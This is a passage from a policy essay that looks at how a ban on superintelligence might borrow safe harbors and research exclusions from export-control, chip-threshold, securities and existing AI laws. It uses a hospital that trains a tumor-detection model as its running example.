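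But a researcher can lose the exclusion by accepting certain contract terms. Berkeley Lab, another national laboratory, warns its staff that the exclusion fails if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if the project restricts who can join the team by citizenship. A sponsor can still check a draft for its own trade secrets or patentable ideas if this causes only a short delay. The exclusion also covers only information that the research produces. A physicist can publish what she learns with a controlled laser, but she may need a license to give a foreign student the manufacturer's confidential design.

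J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on drone technology under an Air Force contract that restricted access to the data. He let graduate students from China and Iran work on the project and took files to China. In 2008 a jury convicted him under the parallel rules for weapons, and he later received a four-year prison sentence. The university's export control officer had warned him, which helped prosecutors show that he had acted willfully. Some universities, including Stanford, avoid this problem by generally refusing contracts that restrict publication.

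Losing the exclusion is usually less serious than this, because the regulations that then apply require no license for most information sent to most countries. Under a ban on superintelligence, a researcher outside the exclusion might fall directly under a criminal statute, with no intermediate layer of regulation.

The hospital would benefit little from an exclusion that required publication. Its engineers might publish a paper on how well their tumor model works, but patient privacy could prevent them from releasing the scans, and a contract with a scanner manufacturer might bar them from releasing the model. The export rules would treat much of this work as proprietary. A publication requirement suits universities far better than organizations that use research to improve their own services.

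### The controls on intrusion software

When governments tried to restrict spyware, security researchers found that the controls fit ordinary research badly. Companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 countries, added such products to the common lists of goods its members agree to control.

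It defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Because the drafters knew that researchers handle such code every day, they controlled the products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

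This precaution failed because of how researchers work. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove that the flaw is real. The exploit is intrusion software, so an email explaining to the browser's maker how it works could count as technology for developing intrusion software, which was on the list.

The United States published a draft of its own rule in May 2015, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The draft would have required a license for every destination except Canada, according to Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. The overreach was partly deliberate. Pillsbury's *Strict Controls Proposed on the Export of Cybersecurity Items* notes that BIS acknowledged the draft covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses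 in their own networks.

BIS received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands, because its security staff in different countries discuss flaws by email, in bug trackers and face to face. Researchers pointed out that attackers would ignore the rule while defenders waited for licenses. Later that year, doubts about how the Wassenaar rules applied in Japan led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws to manufacturers.

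The American controls do not apply to published information, so researchers could have published an exploit without a license. But responsible researchers tell the manufacturer privately and publish only after it has fixed the flaw. The draft would have required a license for that private disclosure, even though it is less dangerous than publishing the exploit immediately.

BIS dropped the draft, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to reopen the text. The American delegation brought in security specialists, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up programs that pay researchers for reporting flaws. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the part about operating intrusion software to "command and control" and excluded ordinary tools for updating software.

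BIS issued an American rule in October 2021, with a new license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The exception allows exports of these products to most of the world without a license, but it excludes some countries and many government customers in others. Exporters also cannot use it if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the product to break into a system without the owner's permission.

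The 2017 exemptions protect conversations with people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the repair. They do not clearly protect a researcher who sends an exploit to a friend abroad for a second opinion, although the American license exception may. The 2017 exemptions cover technical information but not the controlled tools. Microsoft objected to the restriction on government customers because people who work together on a flaw often can't tell whether one of them is employed by a foreign government, but BIS kept the restriction.

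Both proposed bans on superintelligence list hacking as a precursor, and their drafters could repeat the mistake of defining it by technique. Attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so such a definition covers both. The 2017 exemptions worked better because they described an activity, such as reporting a flaw to someone who can fix it. A ban could likewise exempt a firm that trains a model to attack its clients' networks with their written consent, and an evaluator who measures a model's hacking ability and reports the result to its developer.

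The United States published a draft rule first, so the criticism came before anyone there had to obey it. The European Union put the 2013 text into force at the end of 2014, and its researchers worked under the unamended version for about four years. The drafters of a national ban can consult researchers first and correct mistakes by ordinary legislation. A treaty would be harder to correct. Wassenaar members, for example, decide by consensus, so a single government can block a change.

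### The chip thresholds

A number seems to avoid these arguments about purpose. In October 2022 BIS began to require a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it passed both of two limits:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, found by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with
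- a transfer speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second between that chip and others

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its transfer speed was exactly 600, so it needed a license.

The rule included the second limit because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But it applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia just had to bring its chips below one of them. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score as the A100 but a transfer speed of 400. In 2023 it made the same change to its next chip, the H100, and called the new version the H800.

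| Chip | Processing score | Transfer speed (gigabytes per second) | License needed for China under the October 2022 limits? | Under the October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and rewrote its software to make better use of the slow connections between the chips. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of active parameters by the amount of training text and by six. That is about a third of the American bill's threshold for a pause and more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

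In October 2023, BIS removed its limit on transfer speed, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a license, and the A800 and H800 now needed one. It also added limits on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without them, a seller could have divided the same processing power among several smaller chips.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the density limit becomes stricter, and its density of about 2.9 is below the limit of 3.2 for chips that score below 2,400. This is the bunching that Morse and the Italian tax study would lead us to expect. The H20 is slow at training, but its fast memory makes it good at running models that are already trained. The government stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump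 Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

It is hard to call this abuse, since Nvidia obeyed the published limits and sold what they allowed. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned an AI chip to fall below a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her warning is understandable given the aim of slowing China's progress, but it means that a company can't rely on the threshold for long enough to recover the cost of a new product, so the threshold loses much of its value as a guarantee.

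The revised limits also covered a video gaming product, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which has a score of about 5,300. BIS had foreseen this problem and let sellers of chips not designed or marketed for data centers notify it 25 days before export instead of applying for a license. Nvidia still made a slightly slower version of the card for China. The notification option added a purpose test to a purely numerical rule, and an AI ban with a compute threshold might well need one too.

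### Chip sales to China in late 2026

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and began reviewing each application instead (Federal Register, 2026). These chips include Nvidia's H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

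An exporter that meets all these conditions qualifies only for a review, and BIS can still refuse. The rule therefore isn't a safe harbor, even though it has a similar list of conditions.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China had its own restrictions, and in August it began to admit limited deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

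Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

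A Chinese company could also rent chips from a data center in another country, such as Malaysia, even if nobody could ship those chips to China without a license. This was possible because BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains.

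A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to a combined processing score of more than 12 million. About 760 H100s reach that score. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, they would take roughly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations.

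The rule counts the chips in linked data centers that work as one together, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings. It also applies if an operator first puts the chips to a permitted use and later rents them to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. Operators that already provide access above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license.

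Drafters of an AI ban could count the total operations in a training run. That total is closer to what worries them than the speed of one chip, and a developer can't lower it by weakening a connection between chips. But a compute threshold would still have to fall over time. The limits on chips became outdated within a year of their introduction, and BIS has revised them repeatedly since. A developer that begins a year-long run below the threshold would therefore need to know which limit will apply when the run finishes.

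One remedy is to hold each run to the limit in force on the day it starts. A hospital could then finish a run even if the limit fell the next month. The government could keep the power to intervene in runs close to the limit, since these are the ones that better methods might make dangerous.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS extended its controls from chips to model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. It did this through the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. Copying weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

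The new control applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It also covered models that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips, including versions they later modified (BIS, 2025). An exception let companies from listed allied countries receive the weights if they stored them securely.

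Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* reports that models with open weights, which anyone can download, were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The control also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold would therefore rise automatically. If somebody released an open model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer need a license. A developer could make the comparison itself or ask BIS to classify its model.

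Exempting published models and raising the threshold to match them makes sense for export control, because withholding a model from a foreign buyer is pointless if the buyer can download a better one for free. A ban on superintelligence could not use the same rule, because publishing a dangerous system would make it lawful and raise the limit for everyone else. A company in a country without a ban could publish such a system and so raise the threshold in every country that had one.

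The rule was never tested in practice. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

In May 2026 GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury observed that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. A cautious exporter might have kept following the Diffusion Rule, since the next administration could reverse the promise not to enforce it.

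The confusion extended to other controls that the Diffusion Rule had amended. Some exporters were unsure whether they still needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS did not confirm the requirement until May 31, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November 2026 rule removed the control on model weights, 18 months after the press release.

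A government that loses confidence in part of an AI ban should formally repeal or suspend that part, because an announcement alone would give little protection to a hospital engineer who could go to prison.

### When research is the dangerous act

A supporter of a ban could object to any research exclusion modeled on export law. Export controls are meant to keep knowledge and products away from particular people. It is reasonable for them to exempt published research because little is left to protect once the knowledge is public. But a plan to publish would not make a dangerous experiment any safer. The research exclusions in the EU AI Act would already be too wide for a ban on superintelligence.

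This is a strong objection to copying the export exclusion unchanged. American law already treats one field this way. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment somebody creates it, whether or not an official has classified it. The closing phrase of Reagan's directive leaves that statute in force.

Legislators can exclude some AI research from a ban by setting conditions on publication and scale. For example, they could exclude projects whose researchers publish their results and use no more than 10^22 operations a year, a thousandth of the American bill's threshold for a pause. That would be enough for many university experiments, but far too little to train anything like today's leading models.

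Of the two conditions, scale gives more protection, but it limits only what researchers can build. A small experiment might still reveal a much more efficient training method. Supporters of a ban have to decide whether they fear such discoveries enough to restrict small experiments too, as MIRI's draft would for some kinds of research. Those restrictions would protect against a less likely danger and hinder ordinary science much more.

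Publication lets outsiders check that a project is what its researchers said it was, and it makes the exclusion unattractive to a company that wants to keep its methods secret. But it also reveals any dangerous discovery to everyone who can read the paper. The intrusion-software draft had the same problem, because it favored researchers who published an exploit over those who reported it privately.

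The exclusion could therefore accept a confidential report to a regulator in place of publication. A scientist who found a much more efficient training method would keep her protection if she reported it and delayed her paper. Under the export rules, deciding to withhold results can bring the work back under control, which would encourage her to publish when delay would be better.

A confidential report would also suit the hospital, which can't publish its patients' scans. A single H100 running seven hours a night at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 3.7 × 10^21 operations in a year, so the tumor model's overnight training would fit under the annual cap of 10^22. The total could exceed the cap if it also included the operations of the commercial model that writes the agent's code. The hospital can't easily measure those, and the statute would have to specify whether they count.

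## Safe harbors in securities law and AI law

Before a company sells shares or bonds to the American public, it has to register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information about its business. If it willfully skips this step, the people responsible can go to prison for up to five years. The SEC can also sue, and buyers can demand their money back. The Securities Act of 1933 exempts sales "not involving any public offering", but it doesn't define the term. Companies had trouble interpreting those words, much as the hospital would have trouble interpreting "could lead to" superintelligence.

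In *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court tried to settle their meaning. Ralston Purina had sold its staff nearly $2 million of stock without registering it. The company said it had offered the stock only to "key employees", but the buyers included a bakeshop foreman, an electrician and a stenographer. The Court held that an offering is private if those who receive it can "fend for themselves", for example because they already have the kind of information that registration would give them. The company had to prove this, and its good motives were irrelevant. The Court refused to set a maximum number of people for a private offering, though it let the SEC use one to decide which sales to investigate.

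This test is sensible but hard to apply in advance. A company couldn't be sure how much a judge would expect an investor to know. The test also covered everyone who received an offer, so a company could lose the exemption because of one unsuitable person, even if that person bought nothing. If the shares later fell, the other buyers had a reason to look for such a person.

### Regulation D

In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, which includes a safe harbor for private offerings. A company that meets the conditions of either version of Rule 506 may raise any amount of money without having to show that its investors can fend for themselves.

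Rule 506(b) lets a company sell to any number of accredited investors, who are mostly people with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. The company may also sell to up to 35 other people in any 90-day period (SEC, 2025). Those people must understand the risks, or have an adviser who does, and the company must give them more information. The company can't advertise. Rule 506(c), which the SEC added in 2013, allows advertising, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to check that they are.

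A company that meets these conditions is safe from prosecutors, the SEC and its own investors, but only for the failure to register. If it lies about its business, all three can still act against it for fraud.

Regulation D also allows a company to rely on the 1933 exemption after trying and failing to meet the conditions, and the failure creates no presumption against the company. A ban on superintelligence could include a similar clause.

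Rule 508 excuses some mistakes. Suppose a company sells shares to 30 people and forgets to give one of them a required document. Without Rule 508, all 30 might be able to demand their money back. The rule prevents the other 29 from doing so if the company shows that it made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply and that the mistake was insignificant to the offering as a whole. Advertising an offering under Rule 506(b), or selling to too many unaccredited investors, always counts as significant. The SEC can still sue over an excused mistake, so the rule mainly protects companies from private suits.

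The hospital would need a different version of this rule. A ban could let the regulator impose a modest fine, but rule out prosecution, if the hospital's engineers lost the log for one night of the coding agent's work. The board would not have to worry about anyone going to prison for a clerical error.

Since 2013, Rule 506 has also excluded any company with a director, executive officer or promoter who was recently convicted of a securities crime or recently received certain sanctions from a regulator. A company that took reasonable care and didn't know about the conviction or sanction keeps its protection, and the SEC can grant waivers. An AI law could likewise deny its safe harbor to a developer that had hidden a training run. The developer could still ask for an individual ruling, much as an excluded company can still register its shares.

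Section 19(a) of the Securities Act may be the provision most worth copying. It protects anyone who follows an SEC rule in good faith, even if the SEC later repeals the rule or a court strikes it down. The British shops that relied on ministers' advice to keep selling poppers had no such protection, nor did the exporters who relied on a press release about the AI Diffusion Rule. If a ban on superintelligence had a similar clause, an engineer could follow the regulator's published conditions without predicting whether a judge would uphold them.

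### A safe harbor larger than expected

From July 2024 to June 2025, companies raised $378 billion under Rule 506(b) and $24 billion under Rule 506(c), according to the SEC's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate*. They raised $47 billion in initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public, and $1.4 trillion in other registered offerings. These figures exclude pooled funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, which raised another $1.9 trillion under Rule 506(b), according to freewritings.law's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate* (2026). Regulation D offerings of all kinds raised $2.4 trillion in 2025, up from $2.1 trillion in 2024, according to SEC figures that Mondo Visione reproduced.

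Critics say that companies now rely too heavily on the safe harbor. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, argued in a 2023 speech that Regulation D was meant to help small businesses, but that very large private companies now use it to raise money without disclosing what public companies must. As a result, their investors, their employees and the public know less about some of the most important firms in the economy.

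One reason for the growth is that Rule 506 doesn't limit how much a company can raise. Rule 504, another part of Regulation D, has a $10 million limit, and companies raised only $300 million under it in the same year. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the limit, because Rule 506 also frees companies from registering with individual states and Rule 504 does not.

Inflation also contributed, because the SEC has not raised the main income and wealth thresholds for individuals since 1982, when $1 million was worth more than $3 million in today's money. SEC staff estimated that 1.8 percent of households qualified in 1983 and 18.5 percent in 2022. A fixed FLOP threshold similarly admits more capable systems as training methods improve.

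Supporters of the safe harbor answer that wealthy investors can afford to lose money and hire advisers, and that private sales save growing companies a lot of money. They see its heavy use as evidence that it serves a need. This is reasonable if the extra sales do little harm, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence could not accept similarly heavy use of an AI safe harbor. If it had no cap on compute, the largest AI companies would have the strongest reason to use it and the most money to spend on meeting its conditions.

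### Trading plans under Rule 10b5-1

Rule 10b5-1 shows what can go wrong when a safe harbor depends on what somebody knew. Executives often hold a lot of their own company's stock and know important things that investors don't. Trading on that information is insider trading, but most executives need to sell some stock eventually.

In 2000 the SEC gave executives an affirmative defense against insider trading claims. An executive who knows nothing important that the public doesn't can adopt a written plan that fixes the amounts, prices and dates of future trades, or a formula for them. She can then sell under the plan even if she has learned bad news by the sale date. Because she committed to the sale before learning the news, the law treats her as not having traded on it. The defense applies in cases brought by prosecutors, the SEC or private investors.

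As first written, the rule had no waiting period, so an executive could adopt a plan on Monday and sell on Tuesday. She could also cancel a plan before good news came out, because the law punishes trades, not decisions to keep stock. She generally didn't have to tell anyone that the plan existed.

Alan Jagolinzer studied how executives used this freedom in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009). He compared about 117,000 plan trades, made by 3,426 insiders at 1,241 companies, with trades by colleagues who had no plans. The insiders with plans tended to sell after the share price had risen and before it fell. In an early version of the study, they beat the market by about 6 percent over six months, compared with 1.9 percent for their colleagues.

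Share prices often fall back after a rise, so executives who sell at high prices would seem to time their sales well even without inside information. Jagolinzer checked for this and found that it didn't explain the result. He also found that a substantial share of a random sample of plans began shortly before bad news, and that executives tended to cancel plans before good news. These findings don't prove what any one executive knew, but they are hard to explain if executives made their plans without inside information.

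*Gaming the System* (2021), by David Larcker and four coauthors, examined a larger sample of more than 20,000 plans, which about 10,000 executives at over 2,000 companies used to sell stock between January 2016 and May 2020. Sales began within 30 days of adoption in 14 percent of the plans and within 60 days in 39 percent. About half of the plans covered a single trade. The paper identified three warning signs: a short wait before the first sale, a single trade, and a sale before the company announced its earnings for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. Sales with these features tended to come before a fall in the share price, but the pattern faded as the wait grew longer. This suggests that a minority of executives abused the rule while most used it as the SEC intended.

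The SEC amended the rule in December 2022. Directors and officers must now wait until 90 days after adopting a plan, or two business days after the company publishes its results for the quarter of adoption, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Companies trading their own stock have no waiting period, and everyone else must wait 30 days. The amendments also restrict overlapping plans and allow only one single-trade plan a year. Directors and officers must certify that they have no inside information, and companies must disclose when directors or officers adopt or end plans.

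Terren Peizer, the executive chairman of the health-care company Ontrak, was the first person federal prosecutors charged with insider trading based only on such plans. In 2021 he learned that Ontrak might lose its largest customer. He adopted two plans and began selling on the next trading day each time, although two brokers had warned him about the lack of a waiting period. Six days after he adopted the second plan, Ontrak announced that the customer was leaving, and its shares fell more than 44 percent. Prosecutors said Peizer avoided more than $12.5 million in losses. A jury convicted him in 2024, and a judge later sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

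The plans failed to protect Peizer because he already had inside information when he adopted them. Under the 2022 amendments, the second plan would have been useless to him anyway, since the news came out long before the 90-day waiting period ended.

A ban on superintelligence could borrow the idea of a plan written in advance. The hospital's engineers can't know what their coding agent will try tonight, but they can write down which parts of the tumor model it may change, how much compute it may use and when it must stop. If they filed these limits with the regulator, a safe harbor could cover whatever the agent did within them.

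The waiting period would not work as well for AI. It works for stock trades because inside information usually becomes public within a few months and loses its value. If an AI company suspects that a training method will produce a dangerous capability, waiting 90 days does not make the method any safer. The delay would help only if someone at the regulator used the time to read the plan and had the expertise to challenge it.

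### What AI laws protect developers from

Several AI laws and bills already contain safe harbors or similar provisions. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, adopted in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, discriminate unlawfully or produce child sexual abuse material, among other things. Only the state attorney general can enforce these bans. A developer has 60 days after receiving notice to correct a violation, and the penalty for one that can't be corrected is between $80,000 and $200,000.

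A developer can avoid liability under the act if it discovers the violation through outside feedback, its own testing or following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the developer substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This defense rewards companies for looking for problems, whereas under the American superintelligence bill a memo raising concerns could help the prosecution. But it applies only to cases brought by the attorney general. The act gives injured people no new right to sue, and it doesn't affect any claims they have under ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

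The attorney general also can't seek a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. This gives laboratories in Texas clear protection, but it would be too broad for a ban on superintelligence, as would the EU's exclusion for research before sale.

Texas also has a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can test a product under supervision for up to 36 months while the state waives certain rules. State agencies and the attorney general can't punish a participant for breaking a waived rule, but the state can't waive the act's central bans. A ban on superintelligence could work the same way, with a sandbox that relaxes the rules on precursors but never allows superintelligence itself.

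The EU AI Act originally gave each member state until August 2026 to set up at least one sandbox. A participant agrees on a plan with the national authority. If it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaking the act. If the data protection authority also helped supervise and gave guidance, the participant cannot be fined under data protection law either. But it must still compensate anyone it harms, and the act provides no immunity from national criminal law. A hospital that meets these conditions could therefore test its tumor model in a sandbox without risking a fine from the regulator, though an injured patient could sue.

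The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers less protection than a safe harbor would. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A developer may use the code to demonstrate that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission can take the code's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission can still find that a signatory violated the act.

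The code also does not stop private suits. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It does not require people injured by a defective AI system to prove that its maker was careless.

### Immunity for auditors in the 2026 federal drafts

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to assess them every six months (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). Its main liability shield is for the auditors. They would be immune from claims for losses that an audited model causes (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*).

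Developers would get no such immunity, and the draft preserves common-law remedies, so injured people could still sue them. But for three years it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI development. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that this would almost certainly override the Texas act, including its ban on developing systems to produce child sexual abuse material. Developers would then be safe from Texas's penalties without meeting any conditions, so this part of the draft is more like an exemption than a safe harbor.

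In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would override a much narrower set of state rules: those on transparency, outside audits and incident reports that concern catastrophic risks from AI. Developers could still face generally applicable state laws, which would ordinarily include tort law.

The bill would give developers one small protection. It would bar a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in its published report on a model, but would exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that qualified for the exemption would avoid a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The secretary of commerce could still suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer had received a favorable audit. Willfully violating a suspension order would be a crime, according to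 the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The auditors' immunity is much broader. People could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's willful misconduct had caused it. As a matter of law, an auditor that followed the rules could not have committed willful misconduct. If an audited model caused $2 billion of damage to property and hurt nobody, the property's owners could not recover anything from the auditor, however careless the auditor had been.

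There is a reasonable case for this, since few firms would agree to audit a leading AI company if one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock, discussing a similar scheme in Illinois, expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. He argues that in Illinois, only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. The federal bill would remove that threat for auditors and rely mainly on the government's power to grant and revoke their licenses. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praises this power as a way to remove auditors whose work proves unsound. It may work well if officials act promptly, but they might not learn that an audit was poor until a model had done serious damage.

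The RISE Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, would give AI developers immunity from civil suits over errors by products that professionals such as doctors use for their clients. In return, developers would have to publish how they trained and tested the product and what its limits are. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A company that sold hospitals a model that detects tumors might qualify, and a patient whose tumor the model missed would then have to sue the doctor or the hospital.

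Congress has not agreed on any of this. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Another House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

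The table compares the protection that each measure gives to someone who meets its conditions.

| Measure | Prosecution | Action by a regulator | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 506 | Protected, for failure to register | Protected, for failure to register | Protected, for failure to register |
| Rule 10b5-1 | Protected, for insider trading | Protected, for insider trading | Protected, for insider trading |
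| Texas defense for developers | Not covered | Protected from the act's civil penalties | Not covered |
| EU sandbox | Not covered | Protected from fines | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Not covered | Possibly a lower fine | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, for auditors | Not covered | Not covered | Protected, with a narrow exception |
| RISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Protected, except for recklessness or willful misconduct |

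None of the AI measures protects anyone from prosecution. Such protection wasn't needed, because the rules they modify mostly expose companies to fines or damages. A drafter who copied one of these measures into a ban on superintelligence could therefore give the hospital's board a safe harbor that didn't protect its members from prison.

### Should a safe harbor block private suits?

In April 2025 Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, advised California against shielding AI developers from tort claims. They call such safe harbors "a risky bet" when nobody knows how large the risks are or which safeguards work well, and they consider liability well suited to that uncertainty (Weil, Arnold and colleagues 2025, *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*).

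The argument is that a regulator writing a safe harbor has to list the precautions that are good enough. It can do that from long experience in an old industry, such as elevators, but in a new one the list will probably omit something important. A developer that has done everything on the list then no longer has to pay for the harm that results. A developer that might have to pay has a reason to keep looking for better precautions, including ones that no regulator has thought of.

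In the same set of comments, Arnold and Sarah Bernardo also recommend limiting the side effects of AI laws through carve-outs for groups such as small businesses, lighter duties for some developers, and procedures that let a developer earn an exemption, for example if months of use show that its model has not contributed to the risk the law addresses. These measures would excuse developers from regulatory duties but would not affect private lawsuits.

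In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that private bodies authorized and overseen by the government certify AI developers that volunteer to meet their standards. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Supporters of such plans argue that juries are poorly placed to judge technical precautions, that verdicts are unpredictable and come years after the harm, and that developers will not voluntarily accept demanding standards unless they get something valuable in return.

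Supporters can also point out that tort law is least effective against the most serious dangers. A company with assets of £10 billion can't pay for a catastrophe that costs £1 trillion, so the threat of a suit gives it too little reason to prevent one. This is a good argument for adding rules and audits to liability, but a poor one for removing liability, since the threat still has some effect. The point about voluntary standards is more persuasive, but it is much weaker under a ban, because a legislature willing to imprison developers can order them to hire auditors.

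The disagreement also matters less for narrow systems. Doctors and regulators have decades of experience testing diagnostic tools, so they could write a fairly complete list of precautions for a tumor model, which nobody could do for a system that might become superintelligent. Protecting a hospital that followed the list would therefore be less risky.

A ban can leave the question open if its safe harbor protects only against prosecution and leaves private suits as they are. Aguirre's safe harbors likewise leave ordinary liability for carelessness in place. Hospitals already insure against patients' claims, so the board could probably accept that risk.

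## No-action letters

A safe harbor covers only the situations its drafters foresaw. If the hospital's overnight runs fell just outside one, its lawyer could write to the agency in charge, describe the runs and ask whether the staff would object. American financial regulators have answered questions like this for decades. The SEC's *No-Action Letters* explains that the staff consider the facts in the request and, if satisfied, reply that they would not recommend enforcement action.

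### TurnKey Jet's letter

TurnKey Jet was a charter airline in Florida with two business jets. Its customers often wanted to leave at short notice but could not wire the money outside banking hours. In 2018 the company planned to sell them digital tokens that they could exchange for flights at any hour. The tokens would be recorded on a blockchain (a ledger shared among several computers). If they were securities, TurnKey would have to register them. The SEC had recently acted against other companies for selling unregistered tokens, so TurnKey asked the agency about its plan before spending any money on it.

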